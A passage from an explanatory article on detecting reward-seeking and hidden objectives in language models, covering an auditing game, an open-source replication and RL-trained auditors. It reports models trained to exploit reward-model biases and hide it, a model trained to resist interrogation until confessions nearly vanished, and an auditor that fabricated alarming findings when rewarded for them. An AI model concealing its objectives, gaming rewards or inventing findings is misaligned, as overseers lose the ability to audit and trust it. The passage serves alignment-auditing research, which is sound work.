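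Training can work against reward-seeking when the model mispredicts its grader, for example when a hidden check penalises a shortcut that the model expected to be rewarded. The penalty may teach the model to do the task properly, or only to expect hidden checks. Developers can also narrow the gap between what they reward and what they intend. With *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so taking it no longer conflicts with its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still generalise badly.

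### An auditing game with a hidden objective

The tests of reward-seeking start from a short list of rival goals. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, studied whether investigators could find a goal without being given such a list. They trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

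The objective was to get high scores from *reward models*, which score answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to answers with needless decimal places, film recommendations or chocolate in recipes. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing all the biases, then trained it further with rewards for exploiting most of them and for hiding that it did so.

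The researchers left a few biases out of the later training, and the model exploited those as well. We would expect this if the model had the objective of pleasing reward models, but not if it had learned only the habits it was trained on.

All three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's internal activity into features.

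Only one team lacked this access, so the game can't show how much the access mattered or which part of it was decisive. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the biases, and an objective that arose by accident wouldn't come with a written description.

### A harder version of the same model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released the model publicly. They replaced the reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting model again exploited five biases that it had encountered only as descriptions in its training text.

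They also trained the model to resist interrogation. One of the invented biases is a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour, so concealment is part of the objective. Before this training, an automated interrogator could get the model to confess. Afterwards, the confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator knew the biases or could write the start of the model's replies.

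Two less direct techniques had worked on the original model. In one, the model writes the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's. In the other, it continues a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. Marks and colleagues had found that 1.2% of samples from the first technique and 11.4% from the second revealed information about the biases. At those rates, an investigator would need about 250 samples from the first, or 25 from the second, for a 95% chance of getting at least one that reveals such information.

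Both techniques essentially failed on the new model, in 100 samples each. This is a clear change for the description technique, but it could be chance for the one that uses the user's side of the conversation, since a technique that works 1.2% of the time has a 30% chance of failing all 100 times.

Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama model and found a feature that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by quoting a country's population or by urging users to vote. The feature was also active on the documents describing the biases, which suggests that these behaviors share a mechanism.

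It is less clear whether an auditor would have understood this clue. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the objective when they interpreted the feature, and they acknowledge that it might not have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

### Training models to be auditors

Developers increasingly use language models as auditors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, by having it audit models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour.

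Rosu and Wang first rewarded the auditor for alarming findings, or simply for naming the hidden behaviour, and it learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. Half of the training used models with no hidden behaviour, which kept false alarms low.

The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its score for realism rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus's 13.1. That is still low, so the audited models could recognize that they are being tested, which could distort the results.

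Its skill carried over to AuditBench, a set of models whose hidden behaviours come from fine-tuning rather than instructions. Rosu and Wang note that the auditing systems that developers use had largely failed on the AuditBench models trained to resist discovery. Their results show that auditors can improve, but matching Opus 4.6 is a modest standard if existing systems fail on the hardest cases.

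### From planted objectives to unplanned ones

Experimenters know what they planted, so they can tell whether an auditor was right. A method that misses a planted objective could miss a similar one that arose by accident. Success is harder to interpret, because planting may make an objective easier to find. Højmark and colleagues suspect that their small fine-tuning runs instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences. In the auditing game, the training data included a written description of the objective. An accidental objective might also be vaguer than a planted one, or appear only in certain kinds of task.

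Planting an objective can also make it harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model to withstand interrogation, which ordinary training might never do. An auditor that fails on their model might still catch one that had only drifted towards pleasing its grader.

The experiments closest to ordinary development are the hardest to check. Redwood's reward hackers weren't trained on examples of a chosen objective, but their cheating is independent evidence that they had learned to exploit a grader. The o3 run is closer still to ordinary development, and nobody knows what the right measurement for it would have been. To connect work on planted objectives to ordinary training, researchers could run auditors on a series of models with the same flaw in the grader. The first model's objective would be planted, and later models would learn theirs increasingly through reinforcement learning.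 If detection rates fell along the series, success on planted objectives would be a poor guide to success on real ones.
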